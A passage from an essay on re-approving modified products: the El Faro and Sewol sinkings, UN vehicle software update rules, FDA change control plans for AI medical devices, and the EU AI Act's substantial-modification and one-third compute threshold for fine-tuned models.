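The missing analysis would also not have changed the loading for the last voyage. Stability rules set a minimum metacentric height, or GM, a distance that measures how strongly a ship returns upright after a small heel. *El Faro* left port with a GM of about 4.3 feet. In 2016 ABS ran the analysis that nobody had done ten years earlier and found that the ship needed about 2.9 feet to meet the damage standard, while the Coast Guard's engineers calculated 3.3 feet. The ordinary rule for an undamaged ship was stricter on that voyage, and *El Faro* met it with 0.64 feet to spare.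 But with fewer than two tiers of containers on deck, the damage standard could have been the stricter rule, and the ship's stability booklet did not show this.

The stability code for new cargo ships was much stricter. To meet every part of it at full load, *El Faro* would have needed a GM of about 6.8 feet, although the Coast Guard could have relaxed one of the code's criteria.

The ruling might have mattered more for the lifeboats. *El Faro* still had open ones, and the board thought that applying current standards in 2006 could have led to modern lifesaving equipment. Even so, the NTSB judged that the crew could probably not have boarded or launched the boats in that weather with the ship heeled over. The case therefore shows how such a decision can go wrong, and how a safety analysis can go out of date without anyone replacing it, but it does not show that the ship sank because officials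 misclassified an alteration.

### Why El Faro sank

The NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, an illustrated digest of its findings, reconstructs the sinking. The ship sailed close to the centre of Hurricane Joaquin, and the wind heeled it to starboard. Seawater collected on a partly enclosed deck and ran through an open hatch into a hold, where cars broke loose. The captain turned the ship so that the wind would heel it to port and the crew could deal with the hatch. Once the ship leaned that way, the intake for the engine's lubricating oil probably drew in air, and the engine shut down. The ship drifted with its side to the waves, and water came in through the ventilation openings in the hull.

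Investigators attributed most of this to causes other than the conversion:

- **Weather and navigation.** The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to do enough to avoid the hurricane, his use of old weather information and his late decision to muster the crew. It also blamed TOTE's weak oversight and safety management.
- **Loading.** The crew and dockworkers had not secured the cars as the approved manual required, which made them more likely to shift.
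- **Handling of the ship.** The hatch was open, and the engine's oil was below the level given in the operating manual. The crew had no damage control plan.
- **Maintenance.** The Coast Guard's board thought that corroded ventilation trunks had probably made the flooding worse. It inferred this largely from the condition of the sister ship *El Yunque*.

The NTSB thought a loose car had most likely broken a seawater pipe in the hold, letting in some of the water, but the board thought such a break was unlikely to have contributed.

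The board did include the conversion among its contributing factors. The deeper draught had brought the openings in the hull about two feet closer to the sea, and the ship was loaded nearly to its limit with little stability in reserve. The fixed ballast also left the crew with little means of correcting a list. They could use only two small tanks, which held 150 long tons of water each, and moving all of it from one side to the other changed the heel by less than two degrees.

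The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the conversion. The board found that El Faro could not have survived uncontrolled flooding of even one hold in that wind and sea. The conversion reduced the ship's safety margin, but the hurricane would probably have exceeded the original margin too, so the conversion was a secondary factor in the loss.

### The surveyors' part

*El Faro* met the stability rules and was within its load line when it sailed, but the surveys of the closures on its hull openings were weak. In 1982 ABS had told its surveyors that a fire damper, a flap that shuts a ventilation duct, does not generally count as a weathertight closure. A technical manual that ABS prepared for the Coast Guard in 1990 allowed only strong dampers with gaskets. The dampers in *El Faro*'s exhaust ventilators had no gaskets, yet ABS and the Coast Guard kept accepting them as weathertight.

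The rules also contradicted each other. Surveyors treated the ventilators as closed when they assessed the ship's stability and load line, but its certificate of inspection required the crew to keep them open at sea when the ship carried vehicles with fuel in their tanks. The surveyors therefore approved the ship's stability in a different condition from the one in which it sailed.

From December 2010 *El Faro* was in the Alternate Compliance Program, under which ABS did most of the inspections and Coast Guard officers checked the ship once a year. After the loss, experienced Coast Guard inspectors examined other ships in the programme and found long-standing faults that ABS surveys had missed or left unresolved. On *El Yunque* they found holes in the ventilators and dampers that would not close, and the repair list contributed to TOTE's decision to scrap the ship. The board reported that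 classification society surveyors were reluctant to delay a commercial ship and faced no consequences for poor inspections. Some Coast Guard officers lacked the experience to overrule them.

Admiral Paul Zukunft, the head of the U.S. Coast Guard, accepted much of this criticism in *Action by the Commandant* (2017). He wrote that ABS, which classed 92% of the American deep-draught fleet, "can and must do better". He also admitted that the Coast Guard had failed to oversee ABS properly and had not kept up the expertise to do so. But he refused to condemn delegation itself, because the Coast Guard could no longer do without it.

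### Sewol's new cargo limit

*Sewol* was built in Japan in 1994. A South Korean company, Chonghaejin Marine, bought it in 2012 and had a yard add cabins and an exhibition hall high up at the stern. The work increased passenger capacity by 117, to 921. It also made the empty ship 187 tonnes heavier and raised its centre of gravity by about half a metre.

The Korean Register recalculated the ferry's stability and approved it in early 2013 on strict conditions. The cargo limit fell from about 2,400 tonnes to 987, and the ship had to carry well over 1,500 tonnes of ballast water, far more than before.

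On its last voyage the ferry carried more than 2,100 tonnes of cargo, over twice the limit, and only about 760 tonnes of ballast. The extra cargo weighed roughly as much as the missing ballast, so the ship did not float noticeably deeper, and anyone who checked its load line mark would have seen nothing wrong. The ship was in danger because the weight was too high up, which a load line mark does not show.

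The Associated Press reported in May 2014 that *Sewol* had exceeded its cargo limit on 246 trips in 13 months, nearly every trip for which it had reported cargo. The Korean Register had given the new limit only to the owner. The coast guard and the Korean Shipping Association, an industry body that checked ferries before departure, apparently did not know about it.

The Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal, which investigated the accident in 2014, found that the ferry heeled over during a sharp turn because it was not stable enough. Badly secured cargo then slid to the low side, and the heel increased until water came in. Investigators found it harder to settle whether the helmsman or the steering gear caused the turn. A six-member commission examined the raised wreck, and in 2018 three members blamed a steering fault together with poor stability and loose cargo. The other three would not rule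 out an outside force. A regional tribunal in Mokpo rejected the outside-force explanation in 2024.

On any of these accounts, the alteration made the ferry less stable, and the loading reduced its stability much further. Weather played almost no part. Open watertight doors helped the ship sink quickly, and many passengers died because the crew told them to stay where they were. The alteration might have been safe enough if the company had kept to the Korean Register's conditions, which the Register had calculated to make up for the lost stability.

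### A disputed change and a disregarded limit

Re-approval failed at a different stage for each ship. The authorities wrongly decided that *El Faro*'s alteration was not a major conversion. Their definition did not say whether draught was a dimension or how to measure capacity, and the owner had years to argue for the narrower reading. *El Faro* then stayed within its new load line. With *Sewol*, the surveyors recognised the change and worked out a new limit that would have kept the ferry stable. But the owner made more money by exceeding that limit, and the people who checked departures did not know what the limit was.

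The *El Faro* ruling concerned the definition of a major change and *Sewol* concerned cargo checks, so fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. A scheme for AI models could fail in either way. A developer might persuade an authority that an update is minor because it resembles earlier updates that passed. Or an assessor might approve a modified model on condition that certain safeguards stay on, and a firm using the model might switch them off without the assessor or the firm's customers finding out.

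### Reforms

Zukunft agreed to review how the Coast Guard makes and records major conversion rulings, including its use of precedent. The NTSB specifically recommended that the policy treat load line draught as a principal dimension. Congress made the review compulsory in the *Save Our Seas Act of 2018*, which required the Coast Guard to examine "the deference given to precedent" and report back within a year.

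The same act dealt with small alterations that add up. The fructose tanks amounted to about 0.5% of the empty ship's weight. Coast Guard guidance lets an owner submit a detailed calculation for changes of up to 2% in total instead of having the whole ship measured again. But nobody submitted a calculation for the tanks, and without a running record an owner can't tell when the total passes 2%. The act ordered the Coast Guard to make companies record every weight change and keep the records ashore for the life of the ship. Zukunft had preferred periodic surveys of a ship's actual weight, which the Coast Guard had twice tried and failed to introduce.

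The act requires the Coast Guard to publish an annual list of organisations whose delegated surveys missed a major fault that later led the Coast Guard to act against a ship. Maritime Reporter (2018) described a new Coast Guard team that began work that January and oversees classification societies.

Zukunft rejected one of the board's broadest proposals, that all existing cargo ships should meet the latest stability standards. He said the findings did not justify it. Older ships can therefore keep sailing under older standards, so the major conversion ruling is one of the few occasions when an owner may have to meet newer ones.

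South Korea's reforms dealt more directly with alterations and loading. The government restricted alterations that reduce a passenger ship's stability and lowered the maximum age of ferries from 30 years to 25. It also transferred pre-departure checks from the shipping association, whose members owned the ferries, to a public body.

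## Vehicle software and medical AI: approvals that allow for later changes

Shipping rules treat an alteration as an occasional event, usually one that takes the ship into a yard. Makers of cars and medical software expect to keep changing their products after sale, often over the internet, so regulators in both fields have to plan for versions that do not exist yet. Under United Nations vehicle rules, authorities certify the process a carmaker uses to prepare updates. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of future changes to a medical device along with the device itself.

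### Certifying a carmaker's update process

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A national authority, or a testing body it designates, examines a representative vehicle, and the maker then builds copies of the approved type. Separate UN regulations, each with its own tests, cover brakes, steering and other systems.

*UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, covers software that changes after a vehicle is approved. It applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, described its aim as making sure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the type approval.

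To meet the regulation, a maker sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures and records for preparing and releasing updates. RDW's *Software updates* explains that the Dutch approval authority or a testing body audits this system. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate for at most three years and keeps checking during that time that the maker still meets the requirements.

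*Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, by the testing company UL, lists the main procedures. The maker has to know which vehicles need an update, check that the update is compatible with their configuration, and work out whether it affects the type approval. The certificate therefore gives the authority a reason to rely on the maker's judgement about whether the separate approval of the brakes still covers the updated car.

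### The RxSWIN

The RxSWIN ("Regulation x Software Identification Number", where x is the regulation's number) links a vehicle's software to its approval. A car can carry one RxSWIN for its braking software and another for its steering software. According to UL's *Software Update Management System (SUMS)*, the maker defines the RxSWIN, and an inspector can read it from the vehicle to check the approval status of the functions it covers.

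The regulation requires the maker to change the number only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, although UL describes the number as unique to each software version. Two cars can therefore have the same number and slightly different software, provided that one approval covers both versions. The maker also keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each number, with data for checking that nobody has tampered with them.

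An RxSWIN would reveal a mismatch between a vehicle's software and its approval, but only if the maker had correctly decided that the update required a new number. Load line certificates have no equivalent to show a port officer that an altered ship's certificate has lapsed.

### One braking update, step by step

In an invented example, an electric car's motor recovers energy when the driver lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car by up to 0.6 metres per second squared. Owners ask for a stronger effect, so the maker writes an update that raises the limit to 1.8.

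The maker first identifies the cars with the relevant brake controller and checks that the new software works with their other systems, such as stability control. It then asks which RxSWIN the update affects and whether the update changes an approved state. *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software firm itemis, presents these as the central questions. The brake controller's software comes under UN Regulation No. 13-H, the braking rule for cars.

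The maker compares the update with the documents and test results behind the braking approval. Under Regulation 13-H, the brake lamps must stay off when this kind of braking slows the car at 0.7 metres per second squared or less, and must light up above 1.3. The old software never needed to switch the lamps on for this kind of braking, but the new software does, so the approval documents no longer describe the car correctly and the old test results don't cover it.

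The maker applies to the authority that approved the brakes. The authority can accept that the car still complies or ask for a further test report. If it is satisfied, it extends the approval. The maker then changes the RxSWIN, updates the register and releases the software. The maker must also tell owners about the update and make sure the car returns to its previous software or a safe state if the installation fails.

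Suppose the next update to the same controller only fixes an error in how it stores fault messages. No approved characteristic changes, so the maker records its reasoning, keeps the same RxSWIN and releases the update without applying for approval.

The size of the software change matters very little here. Raising the limit might mean changing one number, while the correction might take hundreds of lines of code. The maker can tell the two apart because Regulation 13-H contains measurable requirements for brakes. An authority that certified an AI developer's update process would need similar requirements for the model's behaviour, or the developer would have nothing definite to compare an update with.

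Regulators are still working out how the system should operate. The UN's vehicle forum has passed a revised version of Regulation 156. Certificates will state which version they apply to, because the new one may require changes to the management system, according to *UN R156*, a GlobalAutoRegs page that tracks the amendments. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in April 2026 France proposed amending 15 regulations together, including those on braking and steering, and that a month later the responsible task force was still discussing whether existing approvals would remain valid.

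### When a changed medical device needs a new submission

Medical devices reach the American market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

Once a device has 510(k) clearance, its maker needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently, as the Coast Guard and *El Faro*'s owner did with "major conversion".

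The FDA's test is wider than the load line rule in two ways. A load line certificate ends only if an alteration *would* require more freeboard, which a naval architect can calculate. A device maker needs a new clearance if a change *could* have a significant effect, so it may have to apply before anyone knows the effect. The FDA's test also covers improvements. A maker that changes its software to achieve much better results for patients will probably need a new 510(k), whereas a shipowner whose alteration allows deeper loading keeps the old certificate. The stricter rule makes sense for software because an update meant to improve diagnosis may worsen it for some patients.

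The maker carries out the assessment itself and has to consider unintended consequences, such as an operating system upgrade that disrupts the software controlling a device's hardware. If the maker concludes that the change needs no new clearance, it documents the change and must show its records to FDA investigators on request.

A draft of the 2017 guidance gave examples of minor changes. These included security fixes that affect nothing else and changes that only return a device to its cleared specifications, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. *Time for a Reboot* (2016), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that under the draft the maker should compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version, so small changes since then count together. *El Faro*'s unrecorded weight changes gave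 the Coast Guard the same problem of small changes adding up.

### Plans approved in advance

*Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, discusses "the update problem" that this arrangement creates for AI devices. A regulator can either authorise only the version the maker submitted, which discourages improvements, or authorise a device that keeps changing, without knowing what the device will become.

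The FDA first tried something close to the carmakers' system. In 2017 it began a pilot programme for certifying software developers with good organisational practices, so that their products could get faster reviews, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes. The agency concluded in 2022 that such an approach would need new legislation. Meanwhile, it had proposed a different solution in 2019, the predetermined change control plan. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. A change that is consistent with an approved plan needs no new submission, even if it would otherwise have needed one. (The EU AI Act has a related exemption for changes that a provider determined in advance.)

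FDA issued its current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The December 2024 edition explains the three parts of such a plan in detail.

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also state whether people or software will carry out the updates, how often, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

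The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It includes the pass marks for the tests, which the maker sets before it has the new model. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm's alert on the August edition, adds that makers should state how they will monitor performance after release and when they will return to an earlier version.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with those risks.

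The device must keep its intended use throughout. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and nobody may sell it. This happens automatically, like the lapse of a load line certificate. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

### Inside and outside the plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan for this software allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as before. The retrained model produces significantly fewer false alarms, and detection stays within the agreed margin. The plan covers this change, so the maker updates the labelling, tells users and records the change.

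The maker compares every update with the original device. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. (The FDA's example leaves both figures blank.) An update that detects 88% could pass, given enough test data. A later update that detects 86% would fail, although it is only two points worse than the version it replaces. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, the device could lose two points at every update and still pass.

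In the FDA's contrasting case, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability *before* it starts. Detection and false alarms are no worse. But the plan contains no methods for testing predictions, and the maker wants to advertise the new ability, so it needs a new submission. The guidance gives several other pairs:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
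| Skin lesion analysis | Works on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives advice directly to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retrained for patients with a particular condition, using the agreed tests | The same retraining, but with a different reference standard in the tests |
| Feeding tube checks on X-rays | Detects more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for collapsed lungs |

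In the ventilator case, the plan listed the retraining, but the maker couldn't follow the testing protocol and used a different standard for the correct answers. Even if the new model is just as good, the FDA hasn't approved that way of showing it.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, a device the FDA authorised in 2024 through the De Novo route, has such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before they resort to a surgical biopsy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which its maker, IMVARIA, developed under the plan. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

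The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If the lung capacity figure is missing, the second version uses only the original network. This is a large change by most measures, with a new architecture and new kinds of input, but the researchers describe it as a single modification specified in advance.

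Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The second version detected 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the first. Among the 217 patients without the disease, it correctly ruled it out in 191, compared with 188. The plan allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points on each measure. The share of cases detected rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily.

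The results are good evidence that the update did no serious harm on these patients, but weak evidence that it helped. The ten-point margin was also generous. The first version found only 41% of cases, so a loss of ten points would have meant missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. (The plan also required the new version to meet the original targets, which were above 30% for detection and above 80% for patients without the disease.)

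Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients can't explain a difference in results. But it doesn't test the new version on newer scanners or a different population. A maker that reuses one test set for many updates may also end up choosing changes that happen to suit that set. An AI developer that repeated the same safety tests after every round of fine-tuning would face the same problem.

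### How widely makers use the plans

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 authorised in 2024 (about 17%) had a change control plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. Most makers in 2024 therefore still got approval for a fixed product and would need a new submission for significant changes.

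These figures count plans, not the updates made under them. A maker that stays within its plan makes no new submission, so a list of authorisations can't show how many updates have reached patients or whether they caused harm. To find out, researchers would need to match version histories with recalls and with reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems. That may become easier because, according to Ballard Spahr, a maker must give each new version its own device identifier. For now, the case for the plans rests mainly on their design and on individual examples such as Fibresolve.

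### Models without a single intended use

A change control plan depends on an intended use and a limited range of changes. The alarm software has one job, and two numbers describe most of what matters about its performance. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developer can't list all its uses, let alone set a pass mark for each. Even for ordinary devices, the FDA believes it could seldom judge a change to the approved uses in advance.

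The FDA has faced this problem with devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these systems accept open-ended requests and may respond differently to similar inputs. As of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

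In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper recognises that a device may change because another company has updated the general-purpose model it uses. The options for handling changes range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before release, and include change control plans. But a device maker can hardly plan for updates it does not control. It would need the model's developer to keep the old version available while it tested the new one.

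The main reply to the objection is that a plan can limit how the developer makes updates and set tests that every version must pass, without predicting what each version will be like. Regulation 156 already works partly this way, since the authority certifies a carmaker's procedures without a list of future updates. A plan for a frontier model might allow fine-tuning on certain kinds of data, provided the safeguards stay the same. Each new version would have to stay below a fixed level of dangerous ability and refuse harmful requests almost as reliably as the certified baseline. Any other change, or any failed test, would require a new assessment.

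This would probably work for routine updates, but only if the tests cover the behaviour that matters. When the alarm software in the FDA's example learned to predict emergencies, its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The maker happened to notice the new ability, but the developer of a general-purpose model might miss one, and it might be dangerous. A sensible plan would therefore include an open-ended search for new abilities and treat any significant one as outside the plan.

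The FDA's discussion paper leans towards repeated testing. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls its approach competency-based. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says that after release, makers might run benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. The blog's writers doubt that the agency will accept much uncertainty before approval in exchange for such monitoring, because in their experience it has been reluctant to do so with other devices. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing views on the best approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

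Open-ended answers are also hard to mark. Developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge, and some use its scores to choose between possible updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said what evidence should support an update that an AI judge selected. If the same judge picks the update and tests it, its mistakes will affect both steps. The paper proposes that makers document a separate clinical evaluation in the modification protocol for updates under a change control plan.

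## The EU AI Act: substantial modification and the one-third compute rule

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, and another for the general-purpose models inside them, such as the language model that reads CVs for that tool. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if a later change affects its compliance or purpose. When one firm alters another's general-purpose model, however, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computing the alteration took.

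### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it and sells it under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and show that it does so in a conformity assessment.

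Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains the definition in detail. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies such as Apple and Microsoft. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it does one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
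- it modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). If another firm made the change, that firm becomes the provider, and the original provider must normally give it the information and technical access it needs for the assessment.

The definition comes from EU product law. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law treats a modified product as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone then supplies the product or puts it into use. The maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

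The AI Act's definition omits the Blue Guide's condition about hazard and risk, so a change that makes a system safer could still be substantial. CERRE notes that the definition would even cover a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class. Similarly, the 1930 load line rule cancelled certificates after alterations in either direction.

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption, similar to the FDA's change control plans, for systems that continue to learn after sale, for example from users' feedback. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The system's performance must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

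Providers therefore have some choice about how much to assess at the start. Two firms could release identical updates, and only the firm whose original assessment left the update out would need a new assessment. Similarly, in the load line example, only the sister ship with spare freeboard kept its certificate. Spare freeboard is a physical safety margin, but a broadly worded assessment gives a comparable margin only if the provider has tested the range of changes it describes.

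### A job-screening tool

In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later also uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or test the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions all changed. The retailer would then become the provider of a high-risk system.

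CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves them open:

| Change | What stays the same | What may shift |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Software, data, external applicants only | The range of people and jobs affected |
| HR retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | The kind of data | Accuracy for different demographic groups |
| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Code and training data | Who reaches the shortlist |
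| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | The tool's purpose | Predictive accuracy, significantly |

An HR manager could make this change to the settings in a few minutes without touching the model, yet it may alter the risk to applicants more than retraining would. The definition of substantial modification can cover such a change because it applies to the whole system. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards, and human oversight. Under such guidance, a provider that loosened a filter would have to consider whether it had made a substantial modification, even though the weights were the same.

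A system can also become high-risk without any technical change. A firm that builds an applicant-ranking tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. CERRE considers the case less clear when HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general office assistant to summarise CVs. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if people check the results by hand. Such assistants have usually had no conformity assessment for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline for judging how far their use has changed.

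### A hospital where one update affects other systems

CERRE's hospital example concerns four systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses A's rating to decide how sensitive the alarm should be.
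- System D helps allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's output.

The vendor of A recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were tested with A's old scores. Suppose A used to give a typical 80-year-old patient a risk of 8% and now gives 5%, and C uses its most sensitive alarm for patients above 6%. The patient's condition is the same, but C now alerts a nurse later. The old combination may have worked well partly because A overestimated the risk.

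Nobody has changed C, so its vendor has no modification to assess. *El Faro*'s damage stability analysis went out of date in much the same way. Information about the hospital's systems is also divided between companies, so the vendor of A may not know that C uses its scores. According to CERRE, the Act gives little guidance on how firms should tell each other about modifications. Even a firm that substantially modifies someone else's system appears to have no direct duty to notify the original provider.

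A rule about modifications to individual products can't fully solve this problem. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it would have to record which systems depend on which and test them together after an update.

### Checking the sum of small updates

CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the rules on substantial modification, since providers might otherwise put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. But it recognises that a long series of minor updates could make a system quite different from the one originally assessed. It therefore suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether updates that were each too small to count together amount to a substantial modification.

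This would add something like a ship's renewal survey to a scheme that otherwise depends on individual changes. CERRE doesn't propose an interval and says regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra work for providers. Much of that work would be repeating the original tests on the current version and comparing the results with the originals. A provider that had kept its test data and first version could do this with fairly little effort.

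### General-purpose models: whose change counts

The Act does not specify when a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission answered this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

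Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

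The Commission considers that a model begins with its large pretraining run. Any later changes by the developer, or by someone acting for it, count as part of the same model, whether they are made before or after release. The Commission adopted this view because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A developer can therefore fine-tune its released model as heavily as it likes without creating a new one. It must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

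A downstream modifier, by contrast, becomes the provider of the modified model only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the guidelines. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet without giving them the weights, which can make it unclear who the modifier is. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

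### Working out one third

In the usual estimate of training compute, the number of parameters is the same for the original training and for full fine-tuning, so it cancels out:

6 × *N* × *D*(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × *N* × *D*(original), so *D*(modification) > ⅓ × *D*(original)

The firm thus passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission argues for a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so it could exceed a fixed number of FLOP on the large model but not on the small one.

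The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A third of that is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to fine-tune the model on about 3.3 trillion tokens. That is about 67,000 times the 50 million tokens in the first section's example.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of one of the Act's general thresholds. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The table applies both methods to three invented models, with the equivalent amount of full fine-tuning in brackets.

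| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²² (690 billion tokens) |
| 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ (3.3 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²² (56 billion tokens) |
| 300 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (6.7 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (1.9 trillion tokens) |

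The fallback threshold is stricter than the ordinary rule in all three cases, so a modifier has a good reason to find out how much compute the original model's training used. For the model with 100 billion parameters, the fallback is 60 times lower. The fallback is a hundred times higher for models with systemic risk than for other models. A firm that doesn't know the original compute can therefore use far more compute to modify the third model than the second before it becomes a provider, although the third is the more dangerous kind.

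The amount of compute also depends on the training method. LoRA takes about four operations per weight per token, compared with six when every weight is updated. Fine-tuning the second model on 4 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the firm updated every weight, which is over the threshold, but only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ with LoRA. A firm is unlikely to use LoRA on that scale, but the example shows that the threshold is based on training compute, and two methods can have similar effects on a model while using different amounts of compute.

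The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a modifier that reports 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 2.3 × 10²⁴. For models with systemic risk, the total also includes the compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out testing, failed experiments and the training of a teacher model used in distillation. Leaving out the teacher makes a distilled model's compute total much lower than its abilities suggest. Hacker and Holweg argue that a model distilled from one above a threshold should count as having similar abilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

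### What a modifier has to do

A firm that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document only the changes it made, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. It does not have to reconstruct the original model's history, which it often could not do.

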